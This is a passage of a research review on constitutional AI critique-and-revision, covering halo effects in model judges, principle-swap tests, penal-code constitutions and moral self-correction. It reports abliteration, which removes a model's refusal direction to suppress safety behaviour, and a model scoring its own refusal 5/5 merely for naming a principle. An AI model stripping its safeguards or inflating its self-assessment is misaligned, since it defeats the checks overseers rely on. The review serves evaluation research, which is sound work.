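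The result reversed, with the median judge showing less halo than both human raters on each set: 0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on one, and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, which seems right because the second check was not part of the registered plan and the human raters' figures changed a great deal depending on whether the statistical model included the judges. Still, these results are not good evidence that a person would keep the criteria apart better than a model.

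Sunkavalli also had six of the cheaper judges score each criterion in a separate call. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This supports drawing one principle at a time, as Bai and colleagues did, although some halo remained with separate calls.

### Can a model find the harm in its own answer?

A model can hardly apply a principle about harm if it doesn't notice the harm. Menke and Tan tested whether models notice harm when they critique their own answers. They took four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and suppressed their tendency to refuse by removing a single direction from their internal activations, a technique called abliteration. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts, 15 from each of six categories, then criticised and rewrote its answers. The critique request was always the same general one, so the experiment doesn't test whether the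 models could follow different principles.

The table compares what Menke and Tan observed in the critiques with the models' scores on two tests, before and after abliteration. In one test, models judge whether everyday actions are wrong, and in the other they answer multiple-choice questions about illegal activities.

| Model | Harm detection in critiques | Everyday morality (%) | Illegal activities (%) |
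|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Often identified problems | 60.2 → 59.4 | 86.0 → 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Some failures, but the strongest results overall | 56.8 → 56.2 | 77.8 → 77.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Often missed harm | 73.7 → 71.8 | 88.6 → 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Often missed harm | 73.7 → 53.7 | 89.8 → 82.1 |

Some critiques suggested improvements to a harmful answer that could have made it more dangerous. This looks like the drift described earlier, here toward the familiar value of helpfulness. Llama 3.1 had a different weakness. It often identified the problem but added warnings to the answer and left the harmful content in place. The DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers, removed harmful content entirely in several categories.

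A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the failures. After abliteration, the DeepSeek model had the lowest score in six of the seven categories of the multiple-choice safety test, yet it did best at correcting itself. Qwen still answered 82.1% of the questions about illegal activities correctly, but its score on everyday morality fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, because it nearly always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. A model can apparently recognise harm in one format and miss it in another, and an open-ended critique request is a fairly demanding format.

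Menke and Tan's evidence has several limitations. They chart the rates of harmful answers but don't count how many critiques missed the harm. Abliteration damaged Qwen and Gemma more than the Llama-based models, so the contrast between them may be partly a side effect of the technique. Gemma also wrote its critiques without the system prompt that gave the other models the role of ethical evaluator. All the models are small, date from 2024 and early 2025, and are far less capable than current ones.

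Bai and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their own models. The models picked the better of two answers well over 90% of the time on an earlier set of 221 comparisons, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. But when a model from the same project had to explain in its own words what was wrong with an answer, its explanation was often wrong.

Saunders and colleagues had measured this kind of gap earlier in 2022. They sampled two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In one, they took the answer that the model itself rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and they took the answer with the less serious valid criticism, as judged by people or, on artificial tasks, by a program. If $Q_D$ is the average quality of the answers chosen by detection and $Q_C$ the average quality of those chosen by critique, the gap is

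$$\Delta = Q_D - Q_C$$

A positive gap suggests that the model can tell an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but a negative one for addition and reading comprehension. The gap for summaries stayed about the same as the models grew. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

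They also suggest another explanation, that a model rating summaries may have recognised a weaker writer's style and guessed that the answer was poor without finding a particular flaw. These results come from 2022 models that had learned to criticise from human examples, without a constitution. But they offer a plausible explanation for what Bai and colleagues saw. A model could recognise that a draft was bad, give the wrong reason, and still write a better answer.

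### Scoring critiques against the principle

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored constitutional critiques against the principle each was supposed to apply. Kim and colleagues scored critiques separately from revisions, but on writing tasks.

The closest recent work is *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, in which Bell and colleagues train models to criticise their drafts under a constitution of 8 to 15 principles. During reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for putting its critique in the right format and for producing answers that a judge prefers. The reward doesn't directly depend on whether the critique is correct, so a model isn't penalised for citing the wrong principle if it improves the answer.

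The evaluation does not check the critiques either. Bell and colleagues compare whole answers and score them on each principle. They acknowledge that they can't rule out final answers that are unfaithful to the preceding reasoning. Their trained models revise over 90% of the time on prompts chosen to be fairly difficult, but without a check on the critiques, we can't tell how many of those revisions respond to a genuine violation.

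Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by showing raters a draft and its critique, hiding the principle, and asking them to guess which of the sixteen it was. A second group would guess from the draft alone as a baseline, since a critique of burglary tips will probably mention crime under any principle. The difference in accuracy between the groups would show how much the critique reveals about its principle. The researchers would need to merge the overlapping principles first. If nine of the sixteen were merged into "general harm," a rater who always guessed that category would be right about 56% of the time.

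*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the relevant quality alone, and change after a small edit that alters it. This standard would also suit critiques, and it would add a control to the swap test by checking that rewording a principle leaves the complaint roughly the same.

A language model that rates the critiques might make the same errors as the model that wrote them. On all seven graded-scale datasets that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, the language-model judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On one of them, a set of ratings of assistant replies, average agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. Noisy labels could account for some of that gap. But if the critic and the rater misread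 a principle in the same way, the rater would report that the critique had followed it, so people would need to check at least a sample.

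## Does changing the principle change the revision?

Researchers can test the whole critique-and-revision loop by changing the principle and comparing the revisions. If the revisions are much the same under every principle, the cited principle isn't guiding them, however relevant the critiques look.

### More principles, same score

Bai and colleagues came close to this test when they varied the number of principles in the constitution. The number had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores that a preference model gave the revisions. They still expected a longer list to produce more varied answers, which would help the model explore during reinforcement learning. They say in the body of the paper that they did not study this quantitatively, but they write in a figure caption that they "have found" an improvement in diversity. They may have noticed it while reading samples.

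Suppose the revisions written under principle $i$ have an average harmlessness of $h_i$. Each principle is equally likely to come up, so with $n$ principles the average after one round is

$$H_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

If $H_n$ stays flat as the list grows, the $h_i$ are probably all about equal. That would happen if every principle worked equally well, or if the model ignored the principles and wrote the same polite refusal every time.

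A revision can even get a lower harmlessness score because it follows the cited principle. For example, the earlier draft suggests slashing a neighbour's tyres and jokes that women can't park. Given the principle about misogyny, a model could follow it exactly by removing the joke and keeping the suggestion about the tyres. A blanket refusal would score higher, but it would not be evidence that the model had used the principle.

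In *C3AI*, 15 of the original 58 principles were enough to maintain performance on safety benchmarks. Those principles were instructions for choosing between two answers, so the parallel with revision is loose, but the same two explanations could explain the result. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell and colleagues trained models on two different constitutions and found little difference on benchmarks. But when they read the answers, they found consistent differences in theme, and one model's answers put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

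A better test would score every revision on every principle. If $S_{ij}$ is the average score on principle $j$ of revisions written under principle $i$, the effect of citing a particular principle is roughly

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} S_{ii} - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij}$$

A model would get $T = 0$ if it wrote the same refusal under every principle, but also if it perfectly followed sixteen near-identical principles. The choice of principles therefore matters as much as the scoring.

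### Articles of the penal code

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2022 principles with articles of the French penal code, which are much more specific. A classifier model first sorted each hostile prompt into one or more of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination. The model under test then received the articles for those themes, discussed whether its answer could lead to a violation of any of them, "even minimally", and revised the answer once. For comparison, the same model went through four rounds of the 2022 method.

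The table gives the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful, out of 1,000 prompts for each model.

| Model | Draft | After the 2022 method | After penal-code articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also preferred the penal-code version for all three models. That version took less than half the time, since it needs only one round.

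The gap doesn't show that legal text makes a better principle, because too many other things changed at once. The articles matched the theme of the prompt, whereas the 2022 method draws principles at random. The revision request also included an instruction to take the critique into account, which is absent from Anthropic's revision requests, and a ban on anything that might encourage harm, even in fiction. If many of the adversarial prompts disguise a request as a story, that ban could account for much of the gap.

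Delage and colleagues did not score whether a revision addressed the article in question. Their judges gave a comparison score meant to take some account of usefulness, but in every case it is exactly 100% minus the share of harmful answers, so usefulness made no visible difference to the results.

The article on confidential information shows why a separate score for each article would help. It punishes people who disclose secrets entrusted to them through their position or job. The article probably doesn't cover a user who asks a chatbot for a stranger's home address, so applying it strictly might give the model no reason to refuse. Refusing would be safer, but the model would be basing the refusal on something other than the article.

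Delage and colleagues leave open whether the theme's name would work as well as the full articles, although they mention preliminary evidence in favour of the articles. Giving the model articles from the wrong theme would be a good way to test this.

### Principles that no model follows by habit

The most informative experiment on this question is *Reflect*, in which Bell and colleagues used principles so unusual that a model would hardly follow them by accident. The method differs from the 2022 one in several ways:

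1. The model receives the whole constitution along with the user's prompt, and writes a draft that is supposed to conform to every principle.
2. It rates its own draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If every rating is at least 3, the draft becomes the final answer.
3. Otherwise, it receives the low-scoring principles and writes some reasoning, a critique and a revision, all in a single output.

The comparison is between the draft and the final answer. The constitution is already in the prompt when the model writes the draft, so any improvement is beyond what ordinary prompting achieves.

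Bell and colleagues took 500 prompts from each of two red-teaming datasets and wrote a constitution for each dataset, using principles that the models had not been fine-tuned to follow. The first constitution has twelve principles, including ones that call for a poetic framing, a postcolonial critique, and the Japanese idea of *ma*, which here means leaving some things unsaid. The second has ten, including one about working major events from US history into the answer.

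GPT-4.1 scored the answers on each principle from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as a violation. The table shows the percentage of scores that counted as violations.

| Constitution | Model | Draft | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| Twelve principles | GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Twelve principles | Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
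| Ten principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Ten principles | GPT-4.1 Mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Ten principles | Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 went from violating about 5.7 of the twelve principles per answer to about 1.6. Mistral 7B's average score on the same constitution rose by only 0.035 points, but it nearly halved its violations of the other constitution. The gains seem to depend largely on how much room the draft leaves for improvement. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the smallest model gained about half a point on the twelve principles, while the largest, which started at 4.85, gained less than 0.1.

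The principles change the answers, but most of the change can happen before any critique. With no constitution in its prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 1.68 on the twelve principles. Drafts written with the constitution in the prompt averaged 4.55, and critique and revision raised that to 4.65. In the 2022 method, the model writes its draft without seeing a principle, so any change due to the principles has to come from the critique and revision steps.

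### How far to trust the scores

To check the judge, Bell and colleagues recruited 50 people online to rate answers on the same scale. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on whether an answer violated a principle 89% of the time for the ten-principle constitution and 81% for the other. People agreed with each other 85% and 80% of the time. The judge therefore did about as well as another person would, but that isn't a demanding standard, because two raters who each called a random 10% of cases violations would agree 82% of the time by chance. Two people's ratings on the full scale typically differed by about a point.

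The researchers also think the judge probably favours answers that list the principles explicitly. One of their printed examples shows how this could mislead. Asked for ways to harm people through online trolling, GPT-4.1 Mini wrote a long refusal that recommends "leaving space for silence" and names *ma*, the principle of leaving things unsaid. The model then gave itself 5 out of 5 for *ma*, apparently because the answer said it was following the principle.

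Still, the printed examples include revisions that a model would be unlikely to make without the principles. In one, a parent wants to motivate a child to do chores, and Mistral's draft scores 1 on US history. The critique suggests adding the Great Depression, a John F. Kennedy quotation or the Underground Railroad. The revised checklist includes discussing teamwork using the Great Depression or the Underground Railroad.

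The revision also drops a paragraph saying that every child is unique and that the parent might experiment with different methods. In its self-evaluation, the model had cited that advice in the draft's favour on two other principles, one about cultural norms and one about unclear requests. So the revision fixed the problem the model had flagged but weakened the case for the response on those two principles.

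Something similar happens when Claude Haiku 3.5 revises its advice on taking lecture notes. The model had flagged a principle about local resources, and the revision is full of campus learning centres and free workshops. But it no longer explains what to write in each section of the page, and it omits a remark about the Industrial Revolution, the draft's only historical reference. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that when a model concentrates on one principle, it can do worse on the others, much as the fourth grocery revision lost its warning about the law.

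### When the draft already complies

Bell and colleagues also used a plain constitution of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which GPT-4.1 Mini's drafts almost always satisfied. They compared *Reflect* with their adapted version of Self-Refine, the older feedback loop whose prompts they had rewritten after its critiques drifted towards familiar values. The table shows the average number of tokens (word fragments that models process) per answer and the violation rate.

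| Constitution | Method | Tokens | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve unusual principles | Draft only | 742 | 7.7% |
| | *Reflect* | 3,717 | 3.5% |
| | Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 1.8% |
| | Self-Refine, full | 20,744 | 1.4% |
| Honest, helpful, harmless | Draft only | 159 | 0.27% |
| | *Reflect* | 591 | 0.20% |
| | Self-Refine, one cycle | 4,502 | 0.60% |
| | Self-Refine, full | 9,267 | 0.53% |

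Bell and colleagues call the two methods' violation rates on the unusual principles comparable. That seems generous to *Reflect*, since one cycle of Self-Refine left about half as many violations, though it used about twice as many tokens.

Violations on the plain constitution appear to have doubled after one cycle of Self-Refine, but the counts are too small to show that revision did any damage. If each of the 500 prompts was scored on all three principles, there were 1,500 scores, and the four percentages correspond to 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations. The results do show that a model can use 28 times as many tokens on a good draft without measurably improving it.

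*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* provides a little more evidence. Bell and colleagues trained models to write the draft, critique and revision in one go, and their Qwen model revised every answer. Its violation rate was the same as with ordinary prompting on medical principles and about 0.1 percentage points higher on financial principles, a borderline significant difference. Needless revision seems mostly wasteful, at least for these models and by this measure.

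A self-evaluation step can avoid some of this waste, but it isn't fully reliable. In *Reflect*, the models tended to flag violations where the judge found none, and Bell and colleagues warn that a revision can introduce a new violation.

### Asking for harm

A stricter test is to reverse a principle. Bell and colleagues ran *Reflect* on 500 red-teaming prompts with the plain constitution, then replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" and ran it again. The average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68. Helpfulness and honesty also ended at exactly 4.68, which is either a coincidence or a mistake in the table. The researchers read the answers and found that the tone had become more combative, but the model did not comply with the truly harmful requests. It refused 12% of the queries, but they give no refusal rate for the original constitution, so the reversed principle may not have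 caused those refusals.

This result may be encouraging evidence that safety training held up against a bad principle. It may also show, less encouragingly, that the loop applies the cited principle only where it doesn't conflict with the model's prior training. Both can be true, but the second possibility affects how to interpret ordinary revisions. If a model wouldn't follow a principle that conflicted with its training, a good revision under a compatible principle is weak evidence that the principle was needed. The combative tone fits this second reading quite well, since the model seems to have followed the part of the principle that was compatible with its training.

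The later work on trained models includes three more reversed tests. In the first, Bell and colleagues gave Tulu 3 8B, a small open model, four principles that called for harmful, complicit, deceptive and unsafe answers. The model complied with a harmful request at most twice in about 490 answers, whether they only prompted it, used the *Reflect* steps or trained it to critique and revise. Refusal rates hardly changed, and this time the judge found no rudeness either.

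The second test used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The untrained model complied with 7.5% of them with no constitution, 2.5% with a safety constitution, and 3.1% with the harmful one. An openly malicious instruction may have made the model more cautious. If so, the principle did influence the answers, but in the opposite direction from the one intended.

For the third test, the researchers used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions don't contain enough information to identify the right person, so the correct answer is "unknown". The reversed constitution told the model to pick someone anyway, based on stereotypes. The table shows how often each model correctly answered "unknown".

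| Model | No constitution | Pro-stereotype | Anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted only | 25.7% | 4.5% | 92.4% |
| Trained to critique and revise | 45.1% | 98.2% | 97.0% |

The untrained model followed each constitution. The trained model gave almost the same answers under opposite constitutions, so it seems to have responded to the mention of stereotypes rather than to whether the principles favored or opposed them. It also often answered "unknown" even when a question contained enough information to answer. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 80.0% with no constitution to 10.8% with the pro-stereotype one and 5.4% with the anti-stereotype one.

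This is the clearest case so far of a critique-and-revision process that doesn't apply the cited principle. However, the two models differ in training as well as in whether they write a critique, so comparing them doesn't isolate the critique's effect. The trained model had first learned from critiques by GPT-4.1 and may have picked up some of GPT-4.1's objections along with the format. Reading its critiques under the pro-stereotype constitution should show whether it argued against, misread or ignored the principles.

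### A critic with fewer objections

All of these reversed tests used models with some safety training, whereas Bai and colleagues used a helpful-only model. Such a model should be less likely to refuse a bad principle, so it might well follow it. Following it would be worse for safety but better evidence that the principle steers the revision. Bai and colleagues don't report a reversed test. In their set-up, even a helpful-only model would have been biased towards avoiding harm, because four of the five worked examples in its prompt show an assistant doing so.

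Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared four constitutions in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. These were based on consequentialism (judging actions by their results), Kantian duties, the virtues, and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans. They chose Hermes 3 405B, an open model with only light safety training, to write the critiques and revisions because values from stronger safety training might have interfered with those in the constitution.

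The prompts were the same for every constitution, and a separate copy of a small helpful-only model was trained on each set of revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The trained models were then asked whether they would endorse various moral statements, such as one about always following moral rules whatever the consequences. Their answers reflected the outlooks of their constitutions. For example, a model trained on consequentialist revisions agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with ones about duty, even though all its safety examples came from a single narrow category.

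The training examples contained only the prompts and the answers, so the constitutions could have affected the trained models only through the text of the revisions. The difference could easily have failed to show up in a harmlessness score. In the example that Del Pinal and colleagues use to explain the method, a user asks for the best time of day to rob a convenience store. The revised answer, which could have been written under any of the four constitutions, calls this "illegal and unwise" and declines to help.

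This is good evidence that changing a whole constitution changes the revisions when the model has no strong tendency to resist it. It is weaker evidence about changing a single principle, since each constitution was a developed moral outlook, while Anthropic's sixteen principles are mostly variations on one theme. None of the four constitutions called for harm, either. The missing experiment would give a helpful-only model a reversed principle, with worked examples that don't favour either side.

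## Do revisions fix what the critique names?

A principle can influence the revision through the critique only if the model acts on its own criticism. Bai and colleagues did not measure how often it does. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as coding, maths and creative writing, where researchers can control the feedback or check the result. This evidence suggests that how closely models follow feedback varies greatly with the model and with how much the feedback requires.

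### How researchers measure adherence

A judge model usually reads the draft, the critique and the revision, then gives a score. For their writing tasks, Kim and colleagues used a judge that rates four things from 1 to 10: whether the revision addresses the main requests, how completely it does so, whether it interprets them correctly, and whether the changes are more than cosmetic. This method works for any critique, even one that calls for a warmer tone. But an average score doesn't show which requests the reviser ignored, and a critique with many requests is harder to satisfy than one with a single request.

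Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed procedure in *Seq@K*. Their annotator, Claude Opus 5.5, lists every change the feedback requests and marks whether each request is valid. It then records whether the next attempt meets each request fully, partly or not at all, and quotes the revision as evidence. It isn't told which model wrote the revision or whether the revision passed. A second model, Claude Sonnet, agreed with the annotator's overall category for 80% of a sample of 165 revisions, but no people labelled the revisions.

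In this scheme, a request also counts as met if the previous attempt had already met it, so a revision can get credit for fixing a problem that an inaccurate critique made up. In the grocery example, the third critique is wrong that the answer doesn't say theft is illegal. The revision would still get credit for fixing this unless the annotator rejected the request as invalid.

A program can check some requests, such as a word limit or a banned word, without error, but it can't check whether an answer has become less judgemental.

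A judge's reliability depends on the kind of feedback it checks revisions against. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes every user. They gave the judge an explanation of the fix and asked whether the revision had made it. The judge agreed well with humans, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On feedback from real conversations, kappa was only 0.24. Real users often point out a problem without explaining how to fix it, which leaves the judge with less to check. Constitutional critiques are probably more like this feedback from real users.

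The same experiment exposes a bigger problem. The judge found that a large model had fixed the planted error in 95.6% of its revisions when it received feedback. But it had also fixed the error in 86.3% of revisions when it received none. A high adherence score may therefore mostly reflect faults that the model would have fixed anyway. A fairer measure subtracts that baseline:

$$L = P(\text{request met} \mid \text{critique shown}) - P(\text{request met} \mid \text{critique hidden})$$

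$L$ is about 9 percentage points for the large model. It is about 35 points for a small one, Qwen3-8B, because that model fixed only 42.7% of the errors unaided.

Overall quality scores are a poor substitute for either measure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where the large model had fixed the planted error only with feedback, then had a judge compare its two revisions. The judge preferred the one with the fix only 54.6% of the time. A preference model for harmlessness could easily miss specific fixes in a similar way, so a rising harmlessness score is weak evidence that the revision fixed what the critique named.

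### Feedback that is always right

When a revision leaves a fault in place, the critique may be to blame. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled this out by having a program write the feedback. They used three kinds of task:

- Exact-length: write a given number of words and keep certain phrases.
- Lexical: include given words, sometimes in fixed positions.
- Compositional: write a given number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within a length limit.

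After each attempt, the program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or cut. The model had up to eight revisions. If $c(y)$ is 1 when text $y$ satisfies constraint $c$ and 0 otherwise, success means that

$$J(x,y) = \prod_{c \in \mathcal{C}_x} c(y) = 1$$

where $\mathcal{C}_x$ is the set of constraints for task $x$. A text that meets all the constraints but one therefore counts as a failure.

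Jiang and colleagues tested 19 models on 480 cases of each kind. The table shows the success rates of some of the models, in percent. These rates include cases where the first draft was already right.

| Model | Exact-length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
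| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The best recent models almost always succeed, so language models can act on exact feedback. Most of the others are far less reliable, and the mean success rate across all 19 models is 55.5%. Size doesn't predict success well, since Llama 3.1 8B did much better than a Qwen model four times as large.

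Some models might simply have started with better drafts. To check, Jiang and colleagues gave different revisers the same drafts on 240 exact-length cases.

| Writer of the draft | Success when Llama 3.1 8B revised it | Success when the writer revised it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | 8.3% |

Llama even did better with these drafts than with its own, on which it succeeded 76.2% of the time. The difference must lie mainly in how the models revise.

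In the main experiment, between 79% and 90% of the failed runs, depending on the task, repeated an earlier draft exactly. In a separate test, the researchers kept the draft fixed and varied only the number of words they asked the model to add or remove. One Qwen model's median change in length was zero for every request tested between cutting 10 words and adding 20.

The researchers deleted earlier drafts and feedback from the context to try to stop stuck runs from repeating themselves. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of breaking out of the repetition at the next step by 42 percentage points, but raised its chance of eventually succeeding by only about 11 points. Constitutional AI does something similar in every round, since the revision replaces the draft. That may help it avoid such loops, but it probably doesn't make the revisions much more faithful to the critiques.

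A model can interpret "add seven words" correctly and still miscount, so these word-count results measure how precisely it can edit as well as how it uses feedback. Removing burglary tips takes much less precision.

### Wrong answers that survive good critiques

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with written critiques in *Feedback Friction*. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, received the correct answer to each question and, where available, a worked solution. It had to explain the solver's mistake without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared anyway. The solver could keep trying for up to ten rounds of feedback.

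Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the researchers' estimate of what a model would score if it used all the feedback. On AIME, a maths competition, even the best models finished 15% to 25% short of that estimate. On a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%. The researchers sorted the questions that the strongest solver, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, still got wrong, and attributed most of the failures to its resistance to feedback rather than to bad feedback.

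"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of this, because a critique can correctly identify the faulty step in a proof and the solver may still be unable to do that step. Inability explains the multiple-choice results less well. The models often stuck to one or two options over many rounds, although they could have reached the right answer by crossing off the wrong ones. The researchers ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the subject matter as causes. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

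The critiques did help, though. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy was 26.7 percentage points higher with detailed feedback than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The solvers are all at least a year and a half old, and newer models might do better, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 act well on exact feedback. This would need testing on the same questions.

### Partial fixes and new faults

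A typical critique makes several requests, and a revision can meet some and miss others. Yen and colleagues studied this in coding, instruction following and specialist reasoning, testing models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Of 842 revisions, 44% fully met all the requests in the feedback, 34% met them in part, and 22% met none. These figures exclude another 131 revisions because the feedback on them contained no valid request.

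Some revisions change nothing. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revised attempts, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. A model may also describe a fault correctly without fixing it. In one coding task, the tests called a function by a name that appeared only in the feedback. On its fourth attempt, Qwen noted the mismatch in its explanation and attributed it to a copy-paste error in the task, but still used the old name in its code.

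Other revisions change the wrong thing. In one task, the model was to advise on side jobs and decline off-topic questions. A user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. The feedback was that it should have declined. In each later attempt, the model still argued that painting was relevant. It changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions, so checking only whether the text had changed would have missed the problem.

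A revision can also meet every request and still fail because it breaks a requirement the previous attempt met. Yen and colleagues found this especially often in instruction following and specialist reasoning, where an answer must satisfy many criteria at once. One of their tasks, a review of a podcast package, has 18 requirements. If a revision fixes one of them and has an independent 3% chance of breaking each of the other 17, it leaves all 17 intact only about 60% of the time ($0.97^{17} \approx 0.60$).

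The fourth grocery revision, which lost its warning about the law, looks like the same kind of failure.

### A better critic or a better reviser?

In Kim and colleagues' writing tasks, the reviser affected adherence much more than the critic did. In five comparisons, a larger critic's critiques scored 0.10 to 0.33 points higher out of 10, but adherence changed by only −0.22 to +0.04 points. In four comparisons, a larger reviser raised adherence by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

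A martial-arts story shows how a better critique can lead to worse adherence. An 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the reviser made most of these changes, scoring 8.75 for adherence. A 32-billion-parameter critic suggested reworking the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue together. The judge rated this critique higher, but the same reviser followed only a few isolated suggestions and scored 3.50. Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the pattern, and they warn against concluding that small critics are better in general. The larger critic also suggested more changes, so the same amount of revision would score lower.

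By contrast, an older paper, *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri and colleagues, 2023), reported that revisions followed critiques almost perfectly. GPT-4 wrote 551 prompts with faulty answers and described the fault in each. ChatGPT turned the descriptions into critiques, and three models, including ChatGPT, revised the answers. ChatGPT then scored how well the revisions followed the critiques, and the averages ranged from 4.85 to 4.99 out of 5. When the models wrote their own critiques, those critiques scored only 3.0 to 3.7 for covering the known fault, so the researchers recommended working on critique generation.

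It's hard to know how much the adherence scores mean, because ChatGPT wrote the critiques and also judged the revisions, including its own. Jin and colleagues also used two versions of each critique, one vague and one detailed. Revisions based on the vague version got nearly full marks (4.77 to 4.94) for adherence to the detailed version, which the reviser had never received. The faults may have been obvious without the detail, or the judge may have been generous.

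The two results may be compatible. If a draft has one clear fault, almost any competent model can fix it once the critique names it, so the hard part is finding the fault. When a critique calls for several coordinated changes, the reviser's ability matters more.

### Is moral self-correction superficial?

Research on revisions made for moral reasons is closer to constitutional AI. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model receives only a general instruction, such as to avoid bias, and isn't told what is wrong. They hypothesize that the correction is superficial, in that the model follows the instruction to be moral without finding the fault.

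The researchers repeatedly told Mistral 7B, a small model without safety training, to make its text less toxic. They read 300 cases and found a similar pattern of revision in 87% of them, in which the model tended to keep the toxic phrase and add harmless text after it. In their example, a news item reports the suspension of the footballer Hope Solo for calling the Swedish team "a bunch of cowards". The second version adds that many people found the remark toxic and that she has apologised. The third adds a sentence about its effect on the sport, but the insult remains in all three versions.

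Menke and Tan saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1's revisions. But the Hope Solo example is weak, because the insult was the reason for the suspension and a news report that left it out would be less informative. A clearer test would use text that would be just as informative without the toxic phrase.

The rest of the evidence comes from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments and took the direction in the hidden states that it associated with non-toxic text. They then measured how far the model's own hidden states were from that direction. Their scale runs from 0 to 2, which fits the usual cosine distance. For a hidden state $h$ and a probe direction $w$, that is

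$$\delta = 1 - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

In the later layers, the distance was about 1.03 in the worst case and 0.98 in the best. The researchers took this small difference as a sign that the instructions barely reduce the immorality in the model's internal state. On multiple-choice questions about bias, they found that attention layers, which relate words to each other, moved in the moral direction over successive rounds, while feed-forward layers, where much research locates stored knowledge, moved in the opposite direction.

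A change of 0.05 could easily affect the output. It is about three times the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in Mistral 7B's 4,096-dimensional hidden space, which is about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$.

Another result makes the probe look less informative. When the instruction included the correct answer, the model got every question right, but its hidden states still showed plenty of "immorality" by the same kind of measure. The questions mention stereotypes, so some of that signal may come from the model processing the question. We therefore can't tell from the probe whether the model located the fault.

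Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found the cause of the pattern, and they tested only one small model. They also leave open whether correction is superficial when the model receives detailed feedback about the problem.

The group's next paper, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), took up that last question by having an outside model comment on the answers. Specific criticism evidently helped, since Mistral 7B's average toxicity score fell from 0.053 with no correction to 0.043 with a general instruction and 0.022 with outside feedback. But when the model had to pick the less toxic of two of its own answers, it was right less often than it had succeeded in making answers less toxic. The researchers concluded that a model can improve an answer without recognising which version is better. Toxicity was already so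 low, though, that many of the pairs may have been almost impossible to tell apart.

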